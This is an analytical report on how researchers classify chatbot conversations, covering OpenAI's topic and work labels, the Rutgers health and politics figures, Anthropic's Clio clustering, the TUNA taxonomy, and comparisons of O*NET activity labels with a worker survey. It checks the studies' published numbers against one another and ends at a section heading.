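Counting conversations instead of messages can't explain the gap in Doing. To turn 74.8% of conversations into 39.8% of messages, the other conversations would have to be about 4.5 times as long as the Doing ones. In the table, conversations on the longest topics are only about three times as long as those on the shortest. For work, the non-work conversations would need to be 2.6 times as long as the work ones. That is also unlikely, because Practical Guidance conversations are among the longest and the model labelled 80% of them as work.

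The prompts still refer to the last user message, so the study in effect labels each conversation by how it ends. People often finish with "thanks", but this can explain at most one in twenty of the Greetings and Chitchat labels. A conversation that ends in thanks has at least two turns, and conversations with this label average only 1.05. Because so many conversations in the collection are short, the choice between the last message and a random one matters much less than it would for ChatGPT threads.

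### Labels that don't fit together

Ma and colleagues did not check the three labels they took from the 2025 study against a human reader, but some of the results can be checked against each other. Seeking Information makes up 20.2% of the conversations, while only 13.9% have the intent label Asking. Even if every Asking conversation were also labelled Seeking Information, nearly a third of the Seeking Information conversations would have a different intent label. In the 2025 study, about 90% of Seeking Information messages were labelled Asking.

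Adding Practical Guidance makes the mismatch larger. The two groups together make up 34.9% of conversations, so at most two-fifths of the conversations in them can be Asking, compared with nearly four-fifths in the 2025 study. Phrasing could explain part of the difference. "List the causes of inflation" is a question phrased as a command, and a model might reasonably label it Doing. But the classifier may also have applied the labels differently from OpenAI's. Someone should check the labels by hand before anyone relies on the sharp contrast between Doing in Australia and Asking worldwide.

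The prompts aren't quite identical. OpenAI's includes about five sample messages for most topics, while the version printed in the Australian paper refers to "the examples further below" but leaves them out. The samples determine the label in some of the hardest cases. Without the one about black holes, for instance, a model could easily label a request to explain how something works as Specific Info instead of Tutoring or Teaching, which would lower Practical Guidance and raise Seeking Information. If the team ran the prompt as printed, this could account for some of the missing Practical Guidance, though nobody has measured how much.

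The published topic shares also contain a mistake. The paper lists six topics as the most frequent, from Translation at 9.1% down to How-To Advice at 5.7%, and none of them belongs to Seeking Information. But the three topics in that group total 20.2%, so the largest must be at least 6.7% and should be on the list.

The work label raises a question of definition. The paper describes work as including professional, academic, organisational, technical or productivity-oriented activity, whereas the prompt asks only about "work/employment". On the broader definition, homework counts as work and so does almost anything technical. The effect is visible within topics, where the work shares for Signals can be calculated from the figures that Ma and colleagues report:

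| Topic group | Called work, Australian WildChat | Called work, Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Help | 96.6% | roughly 60% |
| Practical Guidance | 79.6% | 32% |
| Writing | 70.6% | 53% |

So the Australian sample looks work-oriented because conversations within the same topic group get the work label more often than messages do in Signals, not because of its mix of topics. WildChat's users may really have used the chatbot more for their jobs, as the differences between countries suggest. But nearly a fifth of the conversations that the model labelled as work could not be matched to any work activity in O\*NET, so some of them may have had nothing to do with a job.

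The 96.6% figure for Technical Help is especially doubtful. The group includes school algebra and converting kilometres to miles, and a student's programming exercise often looks like a professional's code. The model seems to have labelled technical content as work almost by default.

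## One main subject or several: the Rutgers panel

Health accounts for 10.2% or 22% of ChatGPT conversations in one large American panel, depending on how the researchers count. Both figures come from Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a project that published three reports and a working paper in October 2026. The researchers got the lower figure by counting conversations whose main subject is health, and the higher one by using a classifier to label every conversation as about health or not.

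### The panel and its list

The panel consists of 73,852 people in the United States who opted in and shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 with the researchers. The published figures cover only the 65,689 adults, who had 3.4 million conversations. That is about 17 times as many conversations as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, from more than 50 times as many people.

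The team wrote its own list of 28 subjects rather than using OpenAI's 24 topics. It used a language model to label each conversation's main subject from what the person had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Health and medicine was the most common main subject, ahead of work and making images.

Leaving out the replies keeps ChatGPT's wording from influencing the label. An answer to someone training for a marathon may well warn about injuries and suggest seeing a doctor, even if the runner only wanted a schedule. But some requests are unclear without the reply. If someone uploads a photo of a rash and types "what is this?", the answer may contain the only words that identify the subject.

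Like OpenAI's topics, some of the 28 entries aren't subjects in the ordinary sense. A nurse who asks about a drug dose during a shift is asking about health for work, and the model has to choose between the two. The ranking also depends on how finely the list divides each area. Health might lose first place if symptoms and medicines had separate entries.

The panel is large enough that a share of people near 50% has a margin of error of only about 0.4 percentage points. Selection is a bigger concern than chance, because everyone in the panel agreed to share a year of chats, and people who discuss an illness or an addiction with ChatGPT had more reason than most to refuse. That would make health look less common than it is. Volunteers may also differ from other Americans in age or income, which could push the figure either way.

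### Why one count is twice the other

Unlike the lower count, the higher one includes emotional support, which the team treats as a kind of health conversation, and can include conversations in which health is not the main subject.

Suppose someone wants help writing an email to ask their boss for time off after knee surgery, and also asks how long recovery takes. The main subject is probably work, but the conversation is also about health. Someone who spends an hour describing a lonely week has only one subject, and whether it counts as health depends on the definition of health.

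Emotional support makes up 20% of the health conversations in the higher count, or 4.4% of all conversations. Taking it out leaves 17.6%, which suggests a simple way to divide the gap:

| Count | Share of conversations | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Health as the main subject | 10.2% | |
| About health, without emotional support | 17.6% | 7.4 points |
| About health, with emotional support | 22% | 4.4 points |

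On this reading, secondary subjects account for 7.4 points of the gap and the wider definition for 4.4. This assumes that none of the 10.2% was emotional support and that both counts otherwise use the same definition of health.

If the first assumption is wrong and the 10.2% already includes $x$ percentage points of emotional support, the rest explains only $4.4 - x$ points of the gap, and something else has to explain the other $7.4 + x$. Emotional support therefore accounts for at most 37% of the gap, provided the second classifier also recognised every conversation that was mainly about health.

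The second assumption is more doubtful. Rutgers University reports that classic questions about a symptom or condition make up a quarter of health conversations. It also reports that emotional support is the largest kind, at 20%, so the quarter presumably combines at least two kinds. That leaves 55% of health conversations, or about 12% of all conversations, in neither group. This remainder alone is larger than the main-subject figure. It could include diet, exercise and sleep, and a model choosing among 28 subjects might put a conversation only about a meal plan under food. That conversation would then add to the gap because of the definition, even though it has no secondary subject.

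Based on these totals, secondary subjects could account for nearly all of the gap or very little of it. The project has labels that could narrow this down, because another of its figures counts people who had a conversation with health as "its main or a secondary subject". Counting conversations the same way would keep one definition throughout, so the increase over 10.2% would come only from secondary subjects.

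A study of mental health in WildChat gives some idea of which conversations a wider definition adds. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the researchers scored conversations on the centrality of mental health, help-seeking, clinical language and severity of distress. Conversations that met only the expansive definition tended to mention mental health without focusing on an identifiable person or asking for guidance. If the Rutgers category for emotional support contains many conversations like these, readers shouldn't take its 4.4% as the share in which people use ChatGPT as a therapist. The WildChat researchers propose a tiered taxonomy, which would show how many conversations each wider definition adds.

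### Errors in a yes-or-no label

The two ways of counting can also lead to different mistakes. A model that only has to decide whether a conversation is about health may label it as health because of a passing mention of a headache, whereas a model choosing among 28 subjects has to find that health fits better than the other 27.

Rutgers University lists no error rates beside its headline figures, but the WildChat classifier shows how much such errors can matter. On 370 conversations that people had also labelled, the classifier identified 87% of those about mental health and correctly rejected 95% of the others. But only 67% of its positive labels were right, because few of the conversations were about mental health.

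If the panel's health classifier had the same error rates, the true share behind the measured 22% would be

$$\frac{0.22 - 0.05}{0.87 - 0.05} \approx 20.7\%$$

The total would be only slightly too high, because missed conversations would offset most of the false alarms. False alarms could distort the emotional support share more. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of other conversations as emotional support, the share would exceed 4.4% even with no real cases.

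### Half of the people

Over the year, 49% of the adults had at least one conversation in which health was the main subject or a secondary one.

The average adult in the panel had about 52 conversations. If everyone had exactly that many, and each conversation had a 10.2% chance of being mainly about health, more than 99% of people would have had at least one. The real figure is half that, even though it also counts conversations where health was a secondary subject. Many members must have had only a few conversations, or some must hardly ever ask about health, and probably both are true. There were about 11 conversations mainly about health for each person who raised the subject.

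The share of people who use ChatGPT for health also depends on how long researchers observe them. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, which summarises an OpenAI report from January 2026, reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users sends a health-related prompt each week. The Rutgers panel averages about one conversation per adult per week, so in an average week at most about 10% of its members could have started a conversation mainly about health, or 22% by the wider count.

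OpenAI's weekly figure may be higher because it describes regular users, while the panel's average includes people who seldom open ChatGPT. OpenAI also counts a single prompt, however little of the conversation it takes up.

Surveys also count people, but they rely on what respondents remember and regard as health. Someone who complained to ChatGPT about a bad week may not think of it as a health conversation, although the Rutgers classifier might label it as one. Surveys are better for finding out why people ask chatbots about health. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center report, lists reasons including making one's own diagnosis and learning more about lab results.

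The Rutgers project also compared groups of people, and found that mothers ask about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers. Because the comparison is between parents, it isn't distorted by how many men and women in the panel have children. In the donated histories from Nigeria, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella likewise found a larger share of health conversations among women than among men, with a 95% interval for the difference of 2 to 11 percentage points.

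### Health in the 2025 study

Chatterji and colleagues put 5.7% of messages under Health, Fitness, Beauty or Self-Care, a topic within Practical Guidance. Like the Rutgers figures, this is a reasonable answer to one particular question:

| Figure | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Messages, one per sampled conversation, worldwide, May 2024 to June 2025 | How often does a message fit this topic better than the other 23? |
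| 10.2% | Conversations in the US panel, July 2025 to June 2026 | How many conversations are mainly about health? |
| 22% | The same conversations | How many are about health in a wide sense, including emotional support? |
| 49% | Adults in the same panel | How many people raise health at least once in a year? |
| One in four | Regular users worldwide, early 2026 | How many people raise it in a given week? |

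Someone deciding how thoroughly to test a chatbot's medical answers should look at the 22%, since a dangerous answer can come up in a conversation that is mainly about something else. The 10.2% is better for comparing health with other uses, because each conversation counts under only one subject, so the shares add up to 100%.

Part of the difference between 5.7% and 10.2% comes from health messages that OpenAI's scheme puts in other categories. A question about what a drug is for could be Specific Info, which belongs to Seeking Information, and a message about fear of a diagnosis could be Relationships and Personal Reflection. Requests to translate or edit a medical text fall under Writing, but these probably account for little of the difference. In the Rutgers panel, users ask a question in 80% of the conversations mainly about health, and ask ChatGPT to write or produce something in only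 6%.

Specific Info is therefore the most likely place to find the missing health messages. For it to account for the whole difference, about a quarter of its messages would have to be about health, which seems a lot for a topic that also covers news, history and other facts. OpenAI's 5.7% also includes beauty questions that many people wouldn't call health, which makes the difference even harder to explain.

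Growth over time doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The panel's year began just after the 2025 study's sample ended, but healthcare was still only a little over 5% of messages worldwide in OpenAI's report from the middle of that year. If health conversations in the panel are longer than average, as they appear to be in the Australian part of WildChat, counting messages instead of conversations would raise the panel's figure and widen the gap.

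Americans may simply ask about health more than other users do. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance, including comparing plans and handling claims. People in countries with simpler systems have less need to ask about these things. These messages are also hard to classify, since a disputed hospital bill could be a matter of health, money or law.

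In the Rutgers panel, health's share of conversations peaks at around 5 and 6 am, when it is the main subject of about one in eight. This is a share of the conversations at that hour, so the number of health conversations could still be higher in the afternoon. OpenAI reports that seven in ten healthcare conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. This isn't surprising, because if clinics open from nine to five on weekdays, 76% of the hours in a week fall outside those times.

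### Politics

The panel's figures for politics depend just as much on the definition. About 7.8% of conversations involve politics, government or law. Of these, 53% concern the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% concern society at large. If "politics" means only public debate, its share is therefore about 3.4% of all conversations.

The word "involve" suggests that the 7.8% includes secondary subjects. If so, it shouldn't be compared with the 10.2% for health, which covers main subjects only. The shares of adults who had at least one conversation on each subject are easier to compare, at 47% for politics and 49% for health.

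*The elusive verification*, the project's working paper, studies how people respond to political answers. According to the summary of its findings, most of ChatGPT's answers drew no reaction, but the figure given is for conversations, 19% of which contained a reaction. A person who sends a single message and leaves can't react within that conversation, so short chats may explain some of the missing reactions. When users did dispute an answer, 80% of the disputes asserted a view the user already held.

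Users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and cited an outside source in 0.36%. If these percentages cover all 265,000 of the panel's political conversations, they amount to roughly 580 and 950 conversations. Labels for such rare events have to be extremely precise, because wrongly flagging one conversation in a thousand would produce about 265 false cases. The figures also exclude checks that users make outside the chat and don't mention, such as looking up a claim about a new tax on a government website.

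## Categories built from the conversations themselves

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's clusters about religion and online earning matched none of the 24 topics. Two other projects have gone further in drawing categories from chats. Anthropic's Clio uses language models and a clustering program, so hardly anyone has to read the conversations. Researchers built the Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions (TUNA) by reading more than a thousand conversations.

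### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic uses to study Claude. A small language model first answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, with a short summary that should contain no private details. Another program then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.

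An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into $k$ clusters. If $x_i$ is the embedding for conversation $i$, the algorithm looks for centres $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert x_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

The system assigns each conversation to the cluster with the nearest centre. A larger language model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a description. It then groups the clusters under broader headings, and groups those headings under still broader ones. In the team's cost estimate for 100,000 conversations, 1,000 clusters fall into 100 middle categories, which fall into 10 top ones. To protect privacy, the system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and any whose description still contains private information.

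Tamkin and colleagues show the result for several WildChat conversations. Here are three of them, with shortened titles and the topic that OpenAI's list would probably give:

| Request | Clio's narrowest cluster | Clio's top category | Likely OpenAI topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to use less of a graphics processor when training a language model | Technical guidance on language model development | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields | Computer Programming |
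| Concepts that are real in one philosophical sense but not another | Deep philosophical questions about reality and life | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields | Tutoring or Teaching |
| A multiple-choice question about the American colonists, worth one point | Multiple-choice questions on history and politics | Academic writing, research and educational content | Specific Info |

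Clio's narrow clusters are more informative than OpenAI's topics. The topic label "Specific Info", for example, doesn't show that people paste in quiz questions. But Clio's top categories can be vaguer than OpenAI's groups, since one covers both graphics processors and metaphysics. To get the extra detail, a reader has to work through hundreds or thousands of clusters.

People still shape the clusters by choosing the question the summaries answer and the number of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues also found that conversation types shade into one another, so k-means has to draw some boundaries where there is no gap. Requests for explanations and requests for facts also shade into one another in OpenAI's list, but that list has written definitions that a reader can look up and dispute, which k-means boundaries lack.

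Clio also doesn't solve the problem of conversations with several purposes. For any one question, each conversation gets one summary and ends up in one cluster. The most common fault in the summaries was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations on several topics. The summary of the student's essay thread from the earlier example might therefore omit the remark about nerves before clustering starts. Summarising each request separately, and clustering those summaries, would keep more of the thread.

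### How Anthropic checked it

Anthropic's reviewers checked the system by reading some real chats, which Chatterji and colleagues had ruled out for ChatGPT. They judged the summaries accurate for 93 of 100 randomly chosen conversations. They also found that 99% of the cluster titles for random conversations fitted their contents, and that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there. If summary errors and sorting errors are independent, about nine in ten conversations have both an accurate summary and a suitable cluster.

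In a larger test, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages from 20 known categories. Clio's clusters put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But the team supplied the 20 categories and had Clio match its clusters to them, so the result shows only that the clusters rarely mixed chats from different categories. Clio might not have produced those 20 categories unaided. Each artificial chat was also based on one narrow subject, which makes it easier to sort than a chat that moves between subjects.

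These checks do not show whether a second run on the same conversations would produce the same clusters. Tamkin and colleagues warn that two clusters may describe the same behaviour. If they do, the size of either cluster is only a minimum for how common that behaviour is.

Building categories this way is affordable. The Clio team estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for the summaries. At that rate, processing all 202,590 donated conversations would have cost about $100. A classifier with a fixed list of categories also has to read every conversation, and if its prompt includes well over a hundred sample messages, sending it each time could easily cost more than writing a Clio summary.

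### What happens to trends

The main drawback of discovered categories is that they can change between runs, which makes it hard to compare one period with another. Suppose a June run puts 8% of conversations in a cluster for editing essays. In July, the program splits the same kinds of requests into school essays, with 5%, and university applications, with 3%. Anyone who compared the June cluster with the July cluster for school essays would see a fall from 8% to 5%, even though the share of editing requests hadn't changed.

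There are two ways round this. Researchers could cluster June and July together, which would make the months comparable but change June's published figures every time a new month arrives. Or they could keep June's centres and assign each July conversation to the nearest one. That amounts to using a fixed list, which handles new uses poorly. K-means has no remainder category, so a completely new use would go into whichever old cluster was closest. Researchers could watch for this by tracking how far conversations lie from their centres.

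Results are just as hard to compare across studies. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and other collections and put coding at 15% to 25% of conversations in each. The WildChat team's figure was 6.7%, but the studies differ in unit of analysis, languages and categories, so the two results don't establish how much of WildChat is coding.

Anthropic built Clio, the best-known discovery tool, but relies heavily on fixed questions to follow change. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), the first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index used Clio on about a million conversations from a single week, and the company planned to repeat the exercise every six months. For the September 2025 edition, Anthropic published usage both in bottom-up categories and matched to O\*NET, an externally maintained list that doesn't change with the chats. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic,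 2026) added measures produced by asking Claude the same questions about every transcript, such as whether the use was for work, education or personal purposes.

Anthropic still uses clusters, though. The June edition of its index (Anthropic, 2026) used clusters of requests to show daily habits in chats and in Cowork, one of its products for longer tasks. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 pm as on average. Conversations in tax-related clusters were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. These comparisons work because the same set of clusters covers every hour and day. The June edition also introduces a fixed list of more than 30 kinds of output and assigns each conversation one main output.

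Even a fixed list of categories doesn't guarantee that results stay comparable over time. In the same edition, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and changed other methods, because long-running tasks by AI agents had made chat transcripts a less complete record of use.

### TUNA: what the user does at each turn

Shelby and colleagues built TUNA by hand. Three researchers read 200 conversations, 50 of them jointly, and noted what users were doing in each. They read another 200, and the first author read 499 more to check for anything new. Most of the categories come from these 899 conversations. The team then looked in earlier research for kinds of request that were rare in the conversations, such as trying to identify a film from a half-remembered plot, and added some of them.

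TUNA has three levels. Six modes contain 14 strategies, and these contain 57 request types:

| Mode | Strategies | One of its request types |
|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | Retrieval, Discovery | Direct fact question |
| Information Processing & Synthesis | Clarification, Distillation, Analysis | Explanation request |
| Procedural Guidance & Execution | Guidance, Execution | How-to instructions |
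| Content Creation & Transformation | Generation, Modification | Translation |
| Social Interaction | Sociability, Shared Understanding | Requesting elaboration |
| Meta-Conversation | System Management, Conversation Management, Communicative Status | Persona directive |

The first four modes cover what the user wants to get done, and the other two cover how the user manages the conversation, such as by supplying background, telling the chatbot to play a part, or complaining about its last answer. OpenAI's list covers little of this beyond greetings and questions about the model.

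A message can have as many TUNA labels as apply. If someone politely asks the chatbot to play a pirate and compare two kinds of ship in bullet points, the message contains a persona directive, a stylistic constraint, social etiquette and a comparative analysis.

One of the conversations that Shelby and colleagues annotate is about a data-processing script on AWS Glue, an Amazon cloud service. The last two columns below give the labels that OpenAI's topic and intent prompts would most likely produce:

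| Message, paraphrased | TUNA request types | OpenAI topic | OpenAI intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a script. How does it know which file to read? | Background information, explanation request | Computer Programming | Asking |
| Write a script that shows what you just described | Functional content generation, perhaps also exemplar request | Computer Programming | Doing |
| What happens if the input file doesn't exist? | Inference & prediction | Computer Programming | Asking |

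Every rule for labelling the whole conversation gives the topic Computer Programming, so a single topic label is safe here. The TUNA labels show that the user wants to understand something, asks for an example and then looks for ways it could fail, but they don't show that the conversation is about programming. Nobody could work out what share of use is about programming, health or law from those labels alone. Shelby and colleagues therefore recommend combining TUNA with an analysis of content.

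In the essay thread, by contrast, the OpenAI topic changed with every message, because OpenAI's list has separate topics for editing, translating and other work on text but only one for explaining, writing and repairing code. A conversation about code will therefore look more uniform than one about an essay, even if the two users do equally varied things.

In another annotated conversation, a user gives the chatbot the role of babysitter, asks it to invent a game for two, and then objects that the game is too hard for a four-year-old. TUNA records the objection as feedback on the system's performance. OpenAI's topic classifier would probably label it Creative Ideation, like the request before it, so the topic statistics would not show the complaint. The 2025 study used a separate rating to measure satisfaction, but human readers hardly agreed on it. An explicit complaint should be easier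 to recognise than a mood, though many dissatisfied users just rephrase the request or leave.

### Can people and programs apply it consistently?

Shelby and colleagues settled differences by discussion while building TUNA and did not calculate agreement, so nobody knows yet how well two people would agree on its labels. To test the scheme, the first author labelled 1,247 user messages from 294 new conversations in WildChat and ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share. Every message fitted somewhere in the scheme without a new mode or strategy. This is limited evidence of TUNA's coverage, because the scheme has request types for abandoned and uninterpretable messages, and because the labeller had helped to design it.

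The TUNA paper labels similar requests inconsistently, which suggests that agreement on the request types could be low. It labels a request to write simple malware as functional content generation in one place and a nearly identical request as creative content generation in another. It also labels a question about how a car engine works as an explanation request, but a question about how a particular piece of malware works as a direct fact question. Using only the modes removes the first inconsistency, since both labels belong to Content Creation & Transformation, but not the second, which falls on the same boundary between facts and explanations that causes trouble in OpenAI's list.

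Shelby and colleagues leave a reliable automatic version to later work. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether language models stick to an assigned role, includes a prompt that tells a model to label simulated users' messages with TUNA. The prompt uses only TUNA's upper levels and allows each message one of the four task modes and at most one social or conversational strategy. The pirate request would keep its comparison label but lose at least one of the others.

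*Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024) gives a rough idea of what a classifier might achieve. In that study, GPT-4 classified follow-up questions with 74% accuracy for the user's motivation and 71% for the type of follow-up.

The other comes from *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 10,536 ChatGPT messages from 36 American undergraduates. Two researchers coded 1,882 messages by hand and grouped the resulting 42 codes into five categories. GPT-4o then labelled the full set. On samples of 100 messages per category, its kappa against human judgments ranged from 0.75 to 0.91. So a model can apply categories that people have drawn from chats, at least when there are only a few broad ones.

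In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, a companion paper from the same project, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe that one interaction may serve academic, emotional and practical needs at once. Their prompt nevertheless told GPT-4o to reply with exactly one label, so the results don't show which interactions had mixed purposes.

### Mixing the two approaches

How a scheme gets its categories is a separate decision from how many labels it allows per item. Clio derives its categories from the conversations but assigns each conversation to one cluster. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applies a fixed list of nine functions, such as translation and advice, to WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, and allows several labels per item. Because items can have several labels, the shares add up to about 227% for WildChat and 326% for ShareGPT. A fixed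 list can therefore record mixed purposes and still allow comparison between collections, but it can't reveal uses that aren't on the list.

Researchers can also discover the categories once and then keep them fixed. For *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025), a language model proposed topics from summaries of conversations, the researchers removed overlaps by hand, and a model then labelled each conversation with every topic that applied. This takes more human work than Clio at the start, but afterwards the list is as easy to reuse as OpenAI's.

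A fixed list of categories seems better for regular statistics, because figures from different periods cannot be compared if the categories change. Clustering is more useful for breaking down categories that have grown too broad. Applied to the Specific Info messages, for instance, it would show how many concern health, news or quiz questions. It can also reveal patterns that nobody would think to list in advance. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and they turned out to be a coordinated network. Clustering the Australian WildChat conversations might similarly explain the sudden jump in Self-Expression.

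If discovery leads to a change in the list, the researchers should label the same sample with both the old and new versions. Suppose 10% of the sample falls under Tutoring or Teaching with the old list and 8% with the new one. Readers could then discount a two-point drop at the changeover, because the new list would account for it.

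## Work-activity labels compared with what workers report

Topics and request types describe what people want from a chatbot. Economists also want to know which parts of people's jobs it helps with, so Chatterji and colleagues matched messages to work activities in O\*NET. O\*NET divides work into 332 intermediate activities, such as "Diagnose system or equipment problems", and groups these into 41 general activities, such as "Thinking Creatively".

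### One activity per message

OpenAI's published prompt gives the model the titles of all 332 activities. The model must return the best match with a one-sentence reason, or a code for messages that are unclear or match nothing. The prompt requires direct evidence that the user is trying to carry out the activity, but its sample answers apply a looser standard. One of them labels the query "french revolution causes" as researching historical or social issues, although nothing in the query suggests that the user does research for a living.

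In the 2025 study, five general activities accounted for nearly half of the messages: documenting and recording information, making decisions and solving problems, thinking creatively, working with computers, and interpreting information for others. The team also linked the labels to users' occupations. Making decisions and solving problems ranked first or second in every occupation group with enough data to rank two activities, ahead of selling in sales and teaching in education.

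This is partly because O\*NET places "Edit written materials or documents" under the general activity Making Decisions and Solving Problems, alongside making legal decisions and diagnosing health conditions. A salesperson who asks ChatGPT to tidy an email and a teacher who asks it to shorten a letter to parents can therefore both add to the total for decision-making. People in nearly every office job edit text, so it makes sense that decision-making ranks highly across occupations.

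### The October 2026 data

OpenAI's February 2026 release gave shares of these activities only for the United States. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 October, extended the figures to nearly 100 countries and 165 of the activities. The dataset, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), is free for anyone to reuse. It covers seven quarters, from the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, and excludes company accounts and Codex.

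Decision-making and problem-solving made up 21.6% of American work messages in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026). Thinking creatively followed with 15.6%, and writing up or recording information with 11.8%. The share for decision-making was similar in Germany, at 19.4%.

The headline finding is less striking if many of those decisions are edits. In the earlier American data, editing made up 15.1% of use. If its share was similar in early 2026, it would make up about 70% of the decision-making total. However, the two figures come from different releases and may have slightly different bases. An editing share of just over 6% would still be enough to put decision-making in first place.

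Over the year to early 2026, advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work messages, which Rijo describes as more requests for advice. But O\*NET's general activity is giving advice to others, so a strict reading would cover a consultant preparing recommendations for a client and exclude someone who wants guidance from ChatGPT. The share labelled "Interacting with computers", which covers programming, fell from 11.7% to 6.7% over the same period. Programmers who moved to Codex would have disappeared from the data, so the fall doesn't show that people use AI less for programming.

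Work use has also become more varied. In the 74 countries with complete data, the top ten activities made up an average of 56.0% of work messages at the start of 2025 and 51.1% by the third quarter of 2026.

### Asking workers instead

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) tests labels of this kind against the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. David Deming, who co-authored the paper, is also an author of both the 2025 study and the Signals data. The paper uses four waves of the survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, with about 5,000 people in each and 14,655 employed respondents in total.

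To narrow thousands of possible tasks to a manageable list, the survey began with each worker's occupation. Respondents typed in a job title, chose from suggested matches, and then saw the ten most important tasks that O\*NET lists for that occupation. They ticked the tasks they did in their own job, 4.7 on average, and then those for which they regularly used generative AI. Unlike OpenAI's data, the answers cover any generative AI tool.

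By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The highest adoption rate for any task was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" because some workers use AI in many kinds of work, but many workers who do a given task don't use it.

To compare the survey with chat logs, they treated each task for which a worker used AI as one use, and calculated each activity's share of all such uses. They then set these shares beside published figures from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The table shows the top activity from each source, with shortened titles:

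| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Directing an organization's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |
| Ten largest activities in that source, together | 22.2% | 53.0% | 46.0% | 60.8% | |

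The correlation between the survey's shares and ChatGPT's across all 332 activities is only 0.11. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the activities, is 0.40. A few very large categories cause much of the disagreement. Editing alone accounts for half of the total squared difference between the two sources, and the ten largest gaps account for 87%.

The chat sources don't agree closely with one another either. The correlation is 0.38 between ChatGPT and Claude, 0.26 between ChatGPT and Copilot, and 0.08 between Claude and Copilot.

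### Two emails, one label

Bick and colleagues conclude that chat logs "over-classify chats into generic activities spanning many occupations". For example, a nurse arranging a patient's care and a salesperson trying to close a sale might each paste in a short email asking someone to confirm the time of Thursday's call, and type "make this clearer". O\*NET would count the two requests as parts of different activities, because its titles usually combine what a worker does with the purpose of the work. The text shows only that someone wants help with writing, so the classifier would label both messages as editing.

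A longer message might reveal the purpose, but the classifier could still choose the generic title. The paper's example is an economics professor who asks for help analysing data for a research project. In O\*NET, this belongs to the professor's task "Research topics in area of expertise". But the request looks more like "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which isn't on O\*NET's list for economics professors.

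Labelling whole conversations doesn't seem to solve the problem. The Claude and Copilot figures come from whole conversations, while OpenAI labels single messages with some context, but use is highly concentrated in all three. On the Gini index, where 0 means all activities have equal shares and 1 means one activity has everything, the chat sources score between 0.83 and 0.87, compared with 0.64 for the survey. Extra messages may not help because, for example, ten more about the wording of an email may still not mention the sender's job.

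A better test would be to label the same messages twice, once with the user's occupation in the prompt and once without. If the explanation is right, the editing share should fall sharply when the prompt includes the occupation. The 2025 study had occupations for some users but didn't include them in the classifier's input.

### Counting messages or counting workers

Chat logs count messages and the survey counts workers who use AI for a task, so the two sources would differ even if every label were correct. If 20 workers each send AI two messages to prepare reports, and five each send 24 to fix software, reports make up 80% of uses in the survey (20 of 25) but only 25% of messages (40 of 160).

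The conversion works as it does for conversations of different lengths, with messages per use in place of messages per conversation. If both sources cover the same workers and label every task correctly, we can use it to check whether the number of messages could explain a gap. Editing makes up 15.1% of messages but 0.1% of uses, so people would have to send about 150 times as many messages per editing use as they do per use on average. That ratio is very approximate because the 0.1% is rounded, but even 100 times as many is hard to believe. ChatGPT's users could include an unusual number of professional editors, but it would take an enormous number of them to explain the gap. Most of it must come from how the two sources assign work to categories.

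For gathering information, the required ratio is about seven, which longer exchanges and different users might together produce. The logs and the survey also cover different periods and people. For instance, Claude's early popularity among programmers probably explains part of its 16.7% share for designing computer systems. Bick and colleagues acknowledge such differences but can't say how much each contributes.

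Combining activities into broader categories removes some of the disagreement. The correlation between the survey and ChatGPT rises from 0.11 across the 332 activities to 0.54 across the 37 general O\*NET activities the paper uses, and to 0.58 across nine broader categories. ChatGPT and Claude reach 0.94 across those nine, so much of their disagreement over the 332 activities may come from choosing between similar titles. But one large category can dominate a correlation across only nine points. Copilot remains far from the other sources at every level.

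### The survey has blind spots too

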